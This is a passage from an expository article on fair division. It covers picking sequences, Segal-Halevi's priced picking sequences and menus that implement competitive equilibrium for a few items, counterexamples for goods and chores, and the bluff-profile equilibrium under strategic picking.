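To test whether sincere picks in some order produce a given allocation, we look for an agent who holds her favourite of all the items. She picks it first, and we repeat the step with the remaining items. If every item is picked this way, the order in which the agents picked is a sequence that produces the allocation. If at some point no agent holds her favourite remaining item, no sequence works. For example, no sequence gives Alice the painting and Bob the clock and the ring, because Alice would pick the clock first and Bob would pick the painting first.

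Every Pareto-efficient allocation passes the test. If an allocation fails, then for each agent who still has items left, someone else holds her favourite remaining item. A path from one such agent to the holder of her favourite, then to the holder of that agent's favourite, and so on, eventually returns to an agent it has already visited. If each agent on the resulting loop gives the previous agent that agent's favourite, they are all better off, so the allocation was not efficient.

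The converse is false, as an example with three items shows.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Bob | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Under ABB, Alice takes a and Bob gets b and c, so their totals are 5 and 3. Under BAA, Bob takes a and Alice gets b and c, so Alice's total is 6 and Bob's is 8. Both prefer the second allocation, so the first is reachable but not efficient. Since neither agent is indifferent between any two bundles, any equilibrium must be efficient, so no incomes can make the first allocation a competitive equilibrium.

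Every equal-income equilibrium, however, is reachable, even when ties make it inefficient. If it weren't, the agents on a loop could again exchange items and all be better off. Each agent's new bundle would cost more than her income, and so more than her old bundle. But together the agents would hold the same items as before, at the same total cost, so their bundles can't all cost more. The argument doesn't require equal incomes, so it applies to every competitive equilibrium.

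An envy-free allocation may not be reachable. Suppose Alice values four items at 9, 8, 2 and 1, and Bob values them at 2, 5, 1 and 4. If Alice holds the first and last items and Bob the middle two, each values both bundles equally, so neither envies the other. Each can pick their favourite item first, but then Alice would have to take the last item although she prefers the third, and Bob would have to take the third although he prefers the last.

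Sincere picking can therefore produce any competitive equilibrium if the agents pick in the right order. The test finds that order only from the allocation and the agents' preferences, so an organiser who knows only their incomes can't use it to decide who should pick when.

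## Attaching prices to turns, 2018

In 2018 Segal-Halevi found a way to choose the order of turns from the incomes alone, at least when there are few items. The agents, however, have to know one another's preferences and play a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The method attaches a price to each turn, and the item an agent picks at that turn takes that price. A list of turns with prices is a *priced picking sequence*, or *pixep* in Segal-Halevi's shorthand.

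Suppose Alice has an income of 5 and Bob has 2, and they divide the three heirlooms by the following sequence.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Alice | Bob | Alice |
| Price | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In the SPE, Alice takes the painting, Bob takes the ring, and Alice takes the clock. The painting therefore costs 4, the ring 2 and the clock 1. Alice's items cost exactly 5. She likes them better than any other pair, and she can't afford all three heirlooms, which cost 7. Bob can afford either the ring or the clock but not both, and he prefers the ring. Neither can afford a bundle they like better, so the allocation and the prices form a competitive equilibrium.

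The prices don't affect how the agents play. Tokens are worthless outside the division, so Alice doesn't care whether her painting costs 4 or 1, and she would pick it first at any prices. The prices are only evidence that the outcome is an equilibrium. The sequence amounts to a rule that mentions no particular items. Two of the three possible pairs contain Bob's least favourite item. Alice gets whichever of these two pairs she prefers, with its items priced at 4 and 1, and Bob gets the remaining item, priced at 2.

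Because the rule doesn't depend on particular items, one sequence can work for many different preferences. A priced sequence *implements* competitive equilibrium for given incomes if, whatever the agents' preferences, at least one SPE of the game produces an allocation and prices that form a competitive equilibrium. Segal-Halevi assumes that preferences are monotone, though not necessarily additive, and that no agent is indifferent between two different bundles.

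### Three requirements for the prices

An organiser who knows only the incomes has to set prices that will work for any preferences. Segal-Halevi considers only sequences that meet three requirements:

1. The prices at each agent's turns add up to her income.
2. Prices never rise from one turn to the next, and they fall whenever the next turn belongs to a different agent.
3. The last price is higher than the income of anyone who never picks.

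The first requirement ensures that every agent who picks spends her whole budget on her bundle, so she can't afford one that costs more. This requirement doesn't exclude any allocation, because raising prices can use up leftover money.

The second requirement concerns agents who would have preferred an item that someone else picked earlier. Suppose Alice has an income of 1 and Bob has 2, and both prefer the painting to the ring. If Alice picks first at a price of 1 and Bob second at a price of 2, Bob gets the ring although he could have bought the painting. If Bob picks first at 2 and Alice second at 1, she gets the ring and can't afford the painting. Prices can stay the same between two consecutive turns of the same agent, since she gets both items anyway.

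The third requirement concerns agents such as Carol, who may have an income but no turn. She would prefer any item to nothing, so even the cheapest item must cost more than her income.

### Which bundles still need checking

Confirming an equilibrium requires comparing each agent's bundle with every other bundle, and m items form 2ᵐ bundles. Segal-Halevi rules out most of them by looking only at the turn in which agents picked each item.

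One bundle *dominates* another if the two are different and each item in the second can be matched to a different item in the first that was picked at the same turn or earlier. With four items, the pair from turns 1 and 4 dominates the pair from turns 3 and 4, and also the single item from turn 1. It is dominated by the pair from turns 1 and 2, and by the three items from turns 1, 3 and 4. The pair from turns 1 and 4 is *unrelated* to the three items from turns 2, 3 and 4, meaning that neither bundle dominates the other. None of the three items was picked as early as turn 1, and the pair has too few items to match all three.

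If the prices meet the three requirements, no agent can afford a bundle that dominates her own. For an agent who holds nothing, this follows from the third requirement. Suppose Alice holds something, and pair each of her items with its partner in the dominating bundle. The partner was picked at the same turn or earlier, so it costs at least as much. The dominating bundle must contain an item that someone else picked, because it differs from Alice's bundle and is at least as large. If this item isn't a partner, its price is an extra cost. If it is a partner, a different agent picked it at an earlier turn, so it costs strictly more than Alice's item. In both cases the dominating bundle costs more than Alice's, which already uses up her income.

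The other lemma is that an agent whose turns are all consecutive doesn't want any bundle that her own dominates. Suppose Alice's k turns are consecutive. A bundle that hers dominates has at most k items, each picked no earlier than its partner in her bundle. All of them were still available when she started, so she could have taken them. She took the set of k items she liked best, so she prefers what she has.

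This leaves only two kinds of bundle to check: the unrelated bundles of agents who pick, and the bundles dominated by those of agents who have to wait between turns.

Waiting causes no difficulty if preferences are additive and everyone picks sincerely. Each item Alice picks is her favourite of those left, so she values it more than anything picked later and doesn't prefer a bundle that hers dominates. With prices 4, 2 and 1, a sincere Alice would take the clock for 4, Bob the painting for 2, and Alice the ring for 1. This is a competitive equilibrium, since Alice would rather have the clock and the painting, but they cost 6. However, a strategic Alice would pick the painting first. If preferences aren't additive, an agent may also have no clear favourite. For example, she may want a left shoe only if she can also get the right one.

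### When the prices land on the wrong items

If agents pick strategically, an agent who waits between turns may have several equally good ways to get the same bundle, and the prices may work for only one of them. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same sequence and incomes as before (5 for Alice and 2 for Bob), but divide three other items, x, y and z. Bob values x at 3, y at 2 and z at 1, while Alice values y at 3, x at 2 and z at 1.

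Bob has only one turn and will never use it on z, so Alice is sure to get z. She can't get both x and y, because Bob will take one of them. The best she can do is y and z, worth 4 to her. She can take y first, after which Bob takes x and leaves her z. She can also take z first, because Bob still takes x, his favourite, and leaves her y. Both ways of playing are SPEs, with the same allocation but different prices.

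| Alice opens with | Price of x | Price of y | Price of z | Cost of Alice's bundle, y and z | Cost of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

If Alice opens with y, both equilibrium conditions hold. Each agent's bundle costs exactly that agent's income. The only bundles Alice prefers to hers contain both x and y, and these cost at least 6. Bob has his favourite item, and any two items cost at least 3, which is more than his income.

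If Alice picks z first, Bob still can't afford anything better than x. But Alice could now buy x and y for 3, and they are worth 5 to her, so the prices and allocation are not a competitive equilibrium.

The allocation is as fair as before, because it is still an equilibrium allocation at the prices from the first way of playing. The guarantees attached to an income depend only on who gets which items. But an organiser who takes each item's price from the turn in which it was picked would have no proof of this fairness, and Alice has no reason to choose the opening that would provide it.

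Segal-Halevi's definition allows for this because it requires only that at least one SPE gives a competitive equilibrium. For ABA, the SPE that works is the one in which Alice saves Bob's least favourite item for her last turn. In the heirs' game she has to do this anyway to get the painting.

With two agents who are never indifferent between bundles, all SPEs of a sequence lead to the same allocation, so only the prices can differ. With three agents, we can't simply remove Alice and her items and apply this result to Bob and Carol, even if Alice gets the same bundle in different SPEs, because Bob's and Carol's picks also depend on what Alice would take if they picked differently.

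The argument fails in the six-item example by Goldberg and colleagues. Under the order ABCABC, Alice gets u and w in both SPE allocations, but Bob and Carol divide the other four items differently in each. If the six turns are priced at 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, Alice has an income of 9, Bob 7 and Carol 5.

| Turn and price | Alice, 6 | Bob, 5 | Carol, 4 | Alice, 3 | Bob, 2 | Carol, 1 | Competitive equilibrium? |
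|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice opens with u | u | v | x | w | y | z | yes |
| Alice opens with w | w | x | y | u | v | z | no |

In the lower row, Alice can buy u and v for 5. They are worth 48 to her, while u and w are worth 40. With the same incomes, the second allocation would be an equilibrium at different prices, for example 8 for u, 1.5 for v, 1 for w, 5.5 for x, 4.5 for y and 0.5 for z.

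### Three items and any number of agents

Babaioff and colleagues had already proved that a competitive equilibrium exists with three items for almost all incomes. Priced sequences give a shorter proof, with only two cases. Let a > b > c be the three highest incomes, belonging to Alice, Bob and Carol respectively. Anyone else has less than c.

The two cases use the orders ABC and ABA. The table sorts the bundles by how they compare with Alice's. The numbers are the turns at which the agents picked the items.

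| Order | Alice's bundle | Bundles that dominate it | Bundles it dominates | Unrelated bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 and 2; 1 and 3; all three | 2; 3 | 2 and 3 |
| ABA | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2; all three | 2 and 3; each single item | none |

Bob has only turn 2 in both orders, and Carol has only turn 3 in ABC. No bundle is unrelated to Bob's or Carol's. Turn 3 alone is worse than Bob's bundle, and every other bundle dominates his, while all bundles other than Carol's own dominate hers.

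**If a < b + c, the order is ABC and the prices are a, b and c.** These prices meet all three requirements. Each agent has only one turn, so nobody wants a bundle that their own dominates. The only bundle left to check is Bob and Carol's pair of items, which Alice might prefer to her single item. It costs b + c, which is more than she has.

If a > b + c, the order is ABA and the prices are a − c − ε, b and c + ε, where ε is a small positive number. Alice's prices add up to a, and Carol can't afford even the cheapest item, which costs slightly more than c. Prices fall as required if ε is smaller than both a − b − c and b − c. Both are positive, so a suitable ε always exists.

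In this second case, there are no unrelated bundles, and Bob has only one turn. It remains to show that Alice doesn't want any bundle that hers dominates. The only such bundle to check is the pair from turns 2 and 3, because each individual item is in either this pair or her own bundle, and she always prefers a bundle to any part of it.

Let z again be Bob's least favourite item. Alice gets z together with either x or y, so she first takes whichever of the two she would rather have with z, and leaves z for last. If she prefers y and z, she takes y, Bob takes x, and she gets z. The pair from turns 2 and 3 is then x and z, which she likes less than y and z. The same argument works with x and y swapped. This SPE therefore gives a competitive equilibrium, which completes the proof.

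Two sets of incomes illustrate the cases.

| Incomes of Alice, Bob and Carol | Comparison | Order | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4 | 6 < 5 + 4 | ABC | 6, 5, 4 |
| 10, 5, 4 | 10 > 5 + 4 | ABA | 5.5, 5, 4.5 (with ε = 0.5) |

The orders can't be exchanged. With incomes of 10, 5 and 4, if each agent gets one item, Bob's and Carol's items cost at most 9 together. Alice could buy both, and for some preferences she would want to. With incomes of 6, 5 and 4, if Carol gets nothing, every item must cost more than 4. Alice would need more than 8 for two items, but she has only 6.

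The dividing line is b + c because of the guarantee that Segal-Halevi proved for incomes. If Alice has at least as much money as Bob and Carol together, a competitive equilibrium must give her a bundle she likes at least as much as their two bundles combined. ABC can't ensure this, because Alice might value the other two items together more than her own. The change is abrupt for Carol. If Bob has 5 and Carol has 4, she gets an item when Alice has 8.9 but nothing when Alice has 9.1.

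When a is exactly b + c, neither sequence works for all preferences. With incomes of 9, 5 and 4, Alice could buy the other two items for exactly 9 under ABC. Under ABA, her first item would have to cost more than 5 and her second more than 4, so she couldn't pay for both. Babaioff and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in this case too. Segal-Halevi leaves the case out because such incomes have measure zero.

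Algorithm 1, the paper's summary of the method, misprints this exception as a + b = c, which is impossible if c is the smallest of the three incomes. Segal-Halevi's 2018 slides correctly list the exceptions as a = b, b = c and a = b + c.

With only two agents, there is no c, so ABA works whenever a > b, with prices a − ε, b and ε. The earlier heirloom prices for incomes of 1.1 and 1 follow this pattern, with ε = 0.05.

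The agents also need to know very little in these games. Under ABC, each just takes the best item left. Under ABA, Alice only needs to know which item Bob likes least, and Bob doesn't need to know anything about her.

### Several equilibria for the same incomes

If Alice is much richer than Bob, other orders work too. When a > 2b, the order AAB implements competitive equilibrium at the prices a − b − ε, b + ε and b. The second price has to be above b because the next turn is Bob's, and the first is at least as high as the second if ε is small enough. When a > 3b, the order AAA also works, at the prices a − 2b − 2ε, b + ε and b + ε, because Bob can't afford any item.

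Neither sequence has any unrelated bundles, and nobody waits between turns, so the two lemmas cover every bundle. Since the lemmas hold in any SPE, every SPE of these sequences gives a competitive equilibrium. The same is true of ABC when a < b + c. Among the sequences used for three items, only ABA requires Alice to pick her items in the right order.

If the incomes are 16, 5 and 4, three different orders work. The table applies them to the preferences from the earlier example, in which Bob ranks the items x, y, z and Alice ranks them y, x, z.

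| Order | Prices | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 11.5, 5, 4.5 | y and z | x |
| AAB | 10.5, 5.5, 5 | x and y | z |
| AAA | 5.6, 5.2, 5.2 | x, y and z | nothing |

Depending on the choice, Bob gets his favourite item, his least favourite item or nothing. Even getting nothing is consistent with what his income guarantees. He has a fifth of the total income, so he is entitled to the worst part when he divides the items into five parts. With only three items, at least two of those parts are empty.

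Segal-Halevi considers it intuitively fairer to give Alice everything only if she is much richer, and to leave Bob the last item if the gap is smaller. But the definition of competitive equilibrium does not rank one equilibrium above another, so an organiser who wants to choose between them needs another principle. Segal-Halevi leaves open what that should be.

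## Four or more items, where the method succeeds and fails

With four items, one priced sequence is still enough if Alice's income a is more than twice Bob's income b. Segal-Halevi uses the order AABA with prices a − b − 2ε, b + ε, b and ε. For incomes of 5 and 2 and ε = 0.1, the prices are 2.8, 2.1, 2 and 0.1. As under ABA, Alice leaves Bob's least favourite item until last. She can get any three items except Bob's top three, which cost 6.9, more than her income of 5.

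If Alice has less than twice Bob's income, no single sequence works for all preferences. A sequence fixes how many items each agent gets, but the right number depends on what the agents want. Suppose that the incomes are 3 and 2, and that Bob values the items w, x, y and z at 10, 4, 3 and 2.

- **Alice has the same values as Bob.** In this case she can't get exactly three items. If Bob's only item were w, she could afford it and would prefer it to the other three together. If she held w herself, it would have to cost more than 2 to keep Bob from buying it. Her other two items would then cost less than 1 together, and Bob would buy both, because he prefers any two of x, y and z to the third.
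- **Alice values the items at 14, 12, 11 and 10.** Now she has to get three items. With one item, she would rather buy Bob's three. If each agent had two and Alice held w, both would gain if Bob had w and she had the rest. If Bob held w, she would prefer his pair to hers and could afford it. She can't have all four either, because Bob could buy the cheapest.

### A menu of sequences

Segal-Halevi's solution for b < a < 2b is to let the agents choose from a menu. The 2018 slides by Segal-Halevi give these prices:

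1. Alice may choose ABAB, at a − 2ε, b − ε, 2ε and ε.
2. If she declines, Bob may choose BAAA, at b, b − 2ε, (a − b)/2 + ε and (a − b)/2 + ε.
3. If he declines too, they play AABB, at a/2, a/2, b/2 and b/2.

The prices meet the same three requirements as before, but some agents can now afford bundles that are unrelated to their own. The menu works because an agent who might want such a bundle has already had the chance to get something at least as good. The argument for this starts with the last option.

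Under AABB, Alice takes her favourite pair. She can't afford any three items, but Bob can afford either of hers on its own, since a/2 is less than b. However, he turned down BAAA, which would have given him his favourite item, so he likes his pair better than any single item.

Under BAAA, Bob takes his favourite item, w. He chooses BAAA only if he prefers w to the pair that AABB would leave him. Alice's favourite pair must therefore contain w, since otherwise AABB would give Bob w and another item. Call the other items x, y and z, in order of Alice's preference for combining them with w. She takes x first, then y and z. Bob could afford y and z, but AABB would have left him that pair, and he preferred w. Alice could afford w together with either y or z. But if she had chosen ABAB and taken w first, she would have got a pair at least as good as w and y, because Bob has only one turn before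 her next. She didn't choose ABAB, so she prefers x, y and z to either pair.

Alice chooses ABAB only when Bob would otherwise choose BAAA and she prefers the pair she gets under ABAB to x, y and z together. That pair must include w, so she can take w first. She could also afford x, y and z together for b + 2ε, but she turned down those three by choosing ABAB. Bob can't afford w. The remaining turns are BAB, so he can save the item Alice wants least for last, as Alice does under ABA.

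Suppose the incomes are 3 and 2, Alice values w, x, y and z at 10, 5, 4 and 3, and Bob values them at 9, 4, 3 and 2. Under AABB, Alice would take w and x, leaving Bob with y and z, worth 5 to him. He would therefore choose BAAA to get w, worth 9, and Alice would get the other three, worth 12. Under ABAB, she gets w and y, worth 14, so she chooses it. Bob gets x and z, worth 6.

With ε = 0.1, the prices of w, x, y and z are 2.8, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Alice's bundle costs 3 and Bob's costs 2. Alice would prefer w and x, but they cost 4.7. Any three items that include w cost at least 3.1. She can afford x, y and z for 2.2, but they are worth only 12 to her. Bob would prefer w, or x and y together, but these cost 2.8 and 2.1. The result is a competitive equilibrium.

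Changing how much one agent values w leads to the other two sequences.

| Alice's value for w | Bob's value for w | Order | Alice gets | Bob gets | Prices of w, x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | ABAB | w, y | x, z | 2.8, 1.9, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 6 | 9 | BAAA | x, y, z | w | 2, 1.8, 0.6, 0.6 |
| 10 | 4.5 | AABB | w, x | y, z | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 |

In the second row, Alice can afford w and y for 2.6, but she values them at 10 and her own bundle at 12. In the third row, Bob can afford w for 1.5, but he values it at 4.5 and his own pair at 5.

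The earlier proof by Babaioff and colleagues for two agents and four items has more than a dozen cases, and its allocation and prices depend on the agents' preferences. With the menu, the organiser needs to know only the incomes.

### Three agents

Segal-Halevi extended the menus to three agents with incomes a > b > c by dividing the possible incomes into seven ranges.

| Incomes | Order of picking |
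|---|---|
| a > 2b + c | AABA |
| 2b + c > a > 2b | AABC |
| 2b > a > b + c, and a + c > 2b | ABAC |
| 2b > a > b + c, and a + c < 2b | ABAB if Alice wants it, otherwise BAAA if Bob wants it, otherwise AABB |
| b + c > a > 2c, and 2c > b | ABCB if Alice wants it, otherwise BAAC |
| b + c > a > 2c, and b > 2c | ABAB if Bob wants it, otherwise ABBC if Alice wants it, otherwise BAAC |
| 2c > a | ABCB if Alice wants it, otherwise BACA |

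Incomes of 11, 8 and 5, for example, fall in the fifth range. Alice can choose the sequence ABCB, at prices of 11, 7.5, 5 and 0.5. If she declines, the agents play BAAC, at prices of 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 5. Under BAAC, Bob takes his favourite item, w, and Alice takes her favourite pair from the other three. She therefore chooses ABCB only if she prefers w alone to that pair.

If she chooses w, she can afford some pairs of Bob's and Carol's items, but none of these pairs contains w, so she prefers w. If she declines w, she can still afford it for 8, but she declined it because she prefers her pair. She can't add anything to w, because w and the cheapest other item cost 13 together. Bob, who has w, would need at least 10.5 for any two other items. Carol can afford only the item she gets.

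Segal-Halevi concluded in 2018 that with three agents and four items, an equilibrium exists for almost all incomes. This is true for additive preferences but false for monotone preferences in general, and a corrected version replaced the claim in 2020. The mistake was in the third range, where the order is ABAC.

The problem appears when items come in pairs. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have incomes of 11, 6 and 4 and divide two candlesticks and two bookends. Alice prefers more items to fewer. Among pairs, she likes the candlesticks best, then the bookends, and a mixed pair least. Bob prefers either candlestick to either bookend, and Carol's preferences don't matter.

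Under ABAC, with prices of 6.5, 6, 4.5 and 4, Alice can't get both candlesticks because Bob will take one. She therefore takes the bookends, and Bob and Carol get a candlestick each. But the candlesticks cost 10 together, so Alice could buy them with her 11. No other allocation or prices give an equilibrium either:

- **One agent gets nothing.** It can't be Alice, who could afford anything the others hold. If Bob gets nothing, every item must cost more than 6, so Alice can buy only one and Carol none. If Carol gets nothing, every item must cost more than 4, so Alice can buy at most two and Bob one. In both cases something remains unsold.
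- **Everyone gets something, but Alice gets only one item.** The other three cost at most 10, so she would buy them instead.
- **Alice gets the candlesticks.** One of them costs at most 5.50, and Bob would buy it instead of his bookend.
- **Alice gets the bookends.** The candlesticks cost at most 10, so she would buy them.
- **Alice gets one candlestick and one bookend.** We can assume that everyone spends their whole income. Alice would like to exchange her bookend for the other candlestick, so that candlestick must cost more than her bookend. She would also like to exchange her candlestick for the other bookend, so that bookend must cost more than her candlestick. Bob and Carol's items would then cost more than hers, although they have only 10 between them and she has 11.

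The same reasoning applies throughout the region of incomes where b + c < a < 2b and a < 3c. Additive preferences rule out the counterexample because if the candlesticks are Alice's best pair, each is worth more to her than either bookend, which makes the bookends her worst pair rather than her second-best.

### Four agents and four items

With four agents, a competitive equilibrium may not exist even when preferences are additive. In Segal-Halevi's counterexample, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dana have incomes of 16, 11, 9 and 6. Alice values w, x, y and z at 11, 7, 5 and 3, so she prefers x and y together to w, but prefers w to any other pair without it. Bob ranks the items w, z, x, y, and Carol ranks them x, y, w, z. Dana can have any preferences.

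Suppose first that Dana gets an item. The others have more money and could buy it, so each of them must also have an item. Alice can afford anyone else's item, so hers must be w, her favourite. Bob then has z, because he could afford Carol's or Dana's item. Carol likewise has x, and Dana has y. But x and y together cost at most 9 + 6 = 15, and Alice has 16, so she would buy them instead of w.

If Dana gets nothing, every item must cost more than 6. Alice can then afford at most two items, and Bob and Carol one each, so they must get exactly these numbers. Either Alice has w or she doesn't:

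- **Alice has w and another item.** Bob would buy w if he could, so it must cost more than 11. Alice's other item then costs less than 5, and Dana can buy it.
- **Alice doesn't have w.** She could afford it, so she must have the only pair that she likes better, x and y. One of these costs at most 8. Carol has w or z, likes both x and y better, and has 9 to spend.

So there is no equilibrium. The argument still holds if the incomes change slightly, and adding poorer agents or items of almost no value doesn't create an equilibrium either.

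### Five items and two agents

Segal-Halevi strengthened the result that Babaioff and colleagues obtained from their example of two shoes and three pieces of clothing. With almost the same preferences and a > b > 3a/4, no allocation satisfies even the fairness guarantees that follow from competitive equilibrium. So neither setting prices differently nor giving up efficiency would help.

Alice prefers the pair of shoes to all the clothes, and all the clothes to one shoe with two pieces of clothing. Bob prefers one shoe with one piece of clothing to all the clothes, and one shoe to two pieces of clothing.

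| Alice's bundle | Which guarantee fails |
|---|---|
| At most two items, but not both shoes | Alice has more money than Bob but envies him |
| Both shoes | Bob's income exceeds b/3 + a/2, so he should do at least as well as with one piece of clothing and one shoe |
| All the clothes | Alice envies Bob his shoes |
| One shoe and two pieces of clothing | Alice has over half the total income, so she should do at least as well as with the worse of two parts, the shoes and the clothes |
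| Both shoes and one piece of clothing | Bob has over a third of the total income, so he should do at least as well as with the worst of three parts: one shoe, the other shoe and the clothes |
| Four or five items | Bob has over three quarters of Alice's income, so he should do at least as well as with three of her items |

Prices explain the second row. Bob's cheapest piece of clothing costs at most b/3, and Alice's cheaper shoe costs at most a/2. These bounds add up to less than b exactly when b > 3a/4, and in that case he could afford both.

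### Dividing chores

The same questions arise when people divide chores. Segal-Halevi gives chores negative prices and agents negative budgets. These can be thought of as credits, where each chore earns a certain number and each agent has to earn at least a given number, called her *liability*. In a competitive equilibrium, each agent does the set of chores she dislikes least among those that earn enough credits.

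With two agents, dividing chores is equivalent to dividing *exemptions* from chores, because if Alice is exempt from a chore, Bob has to do it. An exemption is a good, so every equilibrium for goods also gives one for chores. The agents' incomes are swapped, because the agent who can afford more exemptions has the smaller liability.

Suppose w, x, y and z are now chores, and the values from the example with incomes of 3 and 2 measure how much each agent dislikes them. In the market for exemptions, Alice buys those from w and y, and Bob buys those from x and z. Alice therefore does x and z, which earn 2 credits, and Bob does w and y, which earn 3, for a total of 5. If an easier set of chores earned Alice at least 2 credits, exemptions from the rest would cost at most 3, her income, so she would have bought those instead. The same argument applies to Bob, so two agents have an equilibrium for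 almost all liabilities with up to four chores, but not always with five.

With three agents, the equivalence fails because each chore has two exemptions, one for each agent who doesn't do it. In a market for exemptions, one agent could buy both exemptions from the same chore, even though the second is useless to them.

With only three chores, an equilibrium may not exist. In Segal-Halevi's example, Alice, Bob and Carol have to earn 4, 5 and 6 credits. They all dislike chore x least and chore z most, but would rather do x and y together than z alone. They may also receive dummy chores, which earn credits but take no effort, because someone without a real chore would otherwise have no way to earn credits.

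If each agent does one real chore, Alice must do x, Bob y and Carol z, because an agent could always choose the chores of someone with a larger liability. Alice and Bob then earn at least 4 + 5 = 9 credits in total from x, y and any dummy chores they hold. Carol needs only 6, so she would do their chores instead of z.

If someone does no real chores, then Alice does none, because she has the smallest liability. She then holds dummy chores that earn at least 4 credits. Either Bob or Carol must do at least two real chores. That agent could drop the lowest-earning one, keep at least half the credits, and make up the difference with Alice's dummy chores. So this isn't an equilibrium either.

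### When an equilibrium exists

The table shows whether an equilibrium exists for almost all incomes, whatever monotone preferences the agents have. "No" means that, for some preferences, a whole region of incomes has no equilibrium. Brackets show where the answer differs or is unknown if all preferences are additive. For chores, "monotone" means an agent always prefers to do fewer.

| | Up to three items | Four items | Five or more items |
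|---|---|---|---|
| Goods, two agents | Yes | Yes | No (additive: open) |
| Goods, three agents | Yes | No (additive: yes) | No (additive: open) |
| Goods, four or more agents | Yes | No | No |
| Chores, two agents | Yes | Yes | No (additive: open) |
| Chores, three agents | No, with three chores | No | No |

The most important open case is two agents with different additive preferences whose incomes are not nearly equal. In *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets*, Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen (2017) settled other cases by pricing each item at a weighted sum of the two agents' values for it, but this method isn't sufficient here. Their 2019 paper reports that a computer search of small two-agent markets found no counterexample. The question appears to remain open as of late 2026.

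More than two agents are harder to analyse because the items an agent would like to buy may belong to several people. In 2017 it was unknown whether nearly equal incomes are enough to guarantee an equilibrium for three or more additive agents. The four-agent counterexample doesn't answer this because its incomes are far apart. A positive answer would show that some allocation always gives each agent the maximin share she would have if there were one more agent. Babaioff and colleagues found some encouraging evidence in real cases from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things. When they made the incomes slightly unequal, every case with more than two agents had an equilibrium. In 2018, Segal-Halevi guessed that equilibria exist for almost all incomes with two additive agents but not with three.

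More restrictive assumptions give positive results for any number of items. If preferences are lexicographic, the agents can pick one item each, from highest income to lowest, each paying her whole income, and the last agent takes everything left. Nobody can then afford an item she likes better than her own top item.

Babaioff and colleagues also proved that an equilibrium exists for two agents with *leveled preferences*, who always prefer a larger number of items. Political parties might have such preferences if they care first about how many ministries they get and only then about which. Suppose parties with incomes of 3 and 2 share seven ministries. Their proportional shares are 4.2 and 2.8, so the first party gets at least four ministries and the second at least two.

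The seventh ministry goes to the party that would pay more per ministry after receiving it. The first party would pay 3/5 = 0.60 each for five ministries, and the second would pay 2/3 ≈ 0.67 each for three, so the second gets it. The first party then picks its four favourites at 0.75 each, and the second takes the other three at about 0.67 each. Neither can afford another ministry, and the second can't afford to swap one of its ministries for one of the first party's.

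A computer could look for priced sequences in the open cases, as Segal-Halevi suggests, but failing to find one would not prove that no equilibrium exists. Suppose that Alice has an income of 8 and Bob has 7. From best to worst, Alice ranks the pairs of four items wx, wy, wz, xy, xz, yz, while Bob ranks them xy, xz, yz, wx, wy, wz. If w, x, y and z cost 6, 4, 3 and 2, there is an equilibrium in which Alice gets w and z and Bob gets x and y. Any prices that support this allocation and use up both incomes must make w the most expensive item and z the cheapest, so if prices fall with each turn, the order must be ABBA. But under ABBA, Alice would start by taking x. Bob would then take y and z, which he prefers to any pair containing w, so Alice would end up with w and x instead of w and z.

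### What the agents need to know

With a menu, the organiser doesn't need to know the agents' preferences, but the agents must know enough about one another to predict how the game will go. An organiser who knew everyone's preferences could instead check each possible allocation by solving a set of linear inequalities to see whether any prices support it. However, the agents might not report their preferences honestly.

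Alice needs to know more about Bob's preferences here than in a single picking sequence between two agents with additive preferences, where rankings of items are enough. To decide whether to accept ABAB, she has to predict whether Bob would choose BAAA, which depends on whether he prefers w alone to y and z together. Even political parties, Segal-Halevi's example of agents who know one another's preferences, may find such a comparison harder to guess than a ranking.

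If one person guesses the other's values wrongly, the result can fail to be a competitive equilibrium. In the example with incomes of 3 and 2, suppose Alice wrongly believes that Bob values w at 4.5 instead of 9. She then declines ABAB, expecting him to decline BAAA so that she can take w and x. But he chooses BAAA and takes w. Alice gets the other three items, worth 12 to her, at prices of 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Since w costs 2, she could have bought w and y, worth 14 to her, for 2.6.

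The organiser would not notice the mistake, but Alice could, because once the items have prices, each agent needs only her own preferences and income to check whether she could have bought something better.

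## Whether strategic play still gives fair allocations, 2017 to 2026

Priced sequences and menus work only for a few items. Agents with more to divide can pick in rounds, which gives an EF1 allocation if everyone picks sincerely. But agents who know one another's tastes often gain by picking insincerely, and a draft can be both EF1 and strategy-proof only in special cases. Researchers therefore asked whether the allocation is still fair, by the agents' true values, when everyone plays strategically and reaches an equilibrium. They first studied play in which agents submit their rankings in advance.

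### The bluff profile

In 2017 Aziz and colleagues found a pure Nash equilibrium that exists for every picking sequence and any number of agents when agents submit their rankings in advance. Every agent submits the same ranking, which lists the items in the order they would be picked if everyone picked sincerely. They call this the *bluff profile* because each agent acts as if she must take an item immediately or lose it to someone else.

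For the heirs, the common list ranks the clock first, then the painting, then the ring. This ranking made Bob's threat to take the clock credible, but he is bluffing, since he likes the clock least.

The bluff profile gives the same allocation as sincere picking, because at each turn the agent receives the highest remaining item on the common list, which is the one she would have picked sincerely.

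Aziz and colleagues proved that nobody gains by deviating, first for lexicographic preferences and then for all additive ones. *Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2023) gave a more direct proof for round-robin, and a similar counting argument works for every picking sequence. Suppose Alice submits a different ranking while the others keep to the common list. Let t be the position of her rth turn in the sequence. Before this turn she has picked r − 1 items and the others have picked t − r.

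If the top t − 1 items on the list are all gone by then, she holds at most r − 1 of them. If some are left, the others have taken only those top items, because they always take the highest one available. They then hold t − r of them, which again leaves at most r − 1 for Alice. So if we sort her new bundle by the common list, her rth item is at position t or later. In the bluff profile, this item was still available at her rth turn, when she received her favourite of those left. So none of her new items is better for her than the one it replaces.

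In the heirs' game, Alice's second turn is the third in the sequence, so she can get at most one of the top two items, the clock and the painting.

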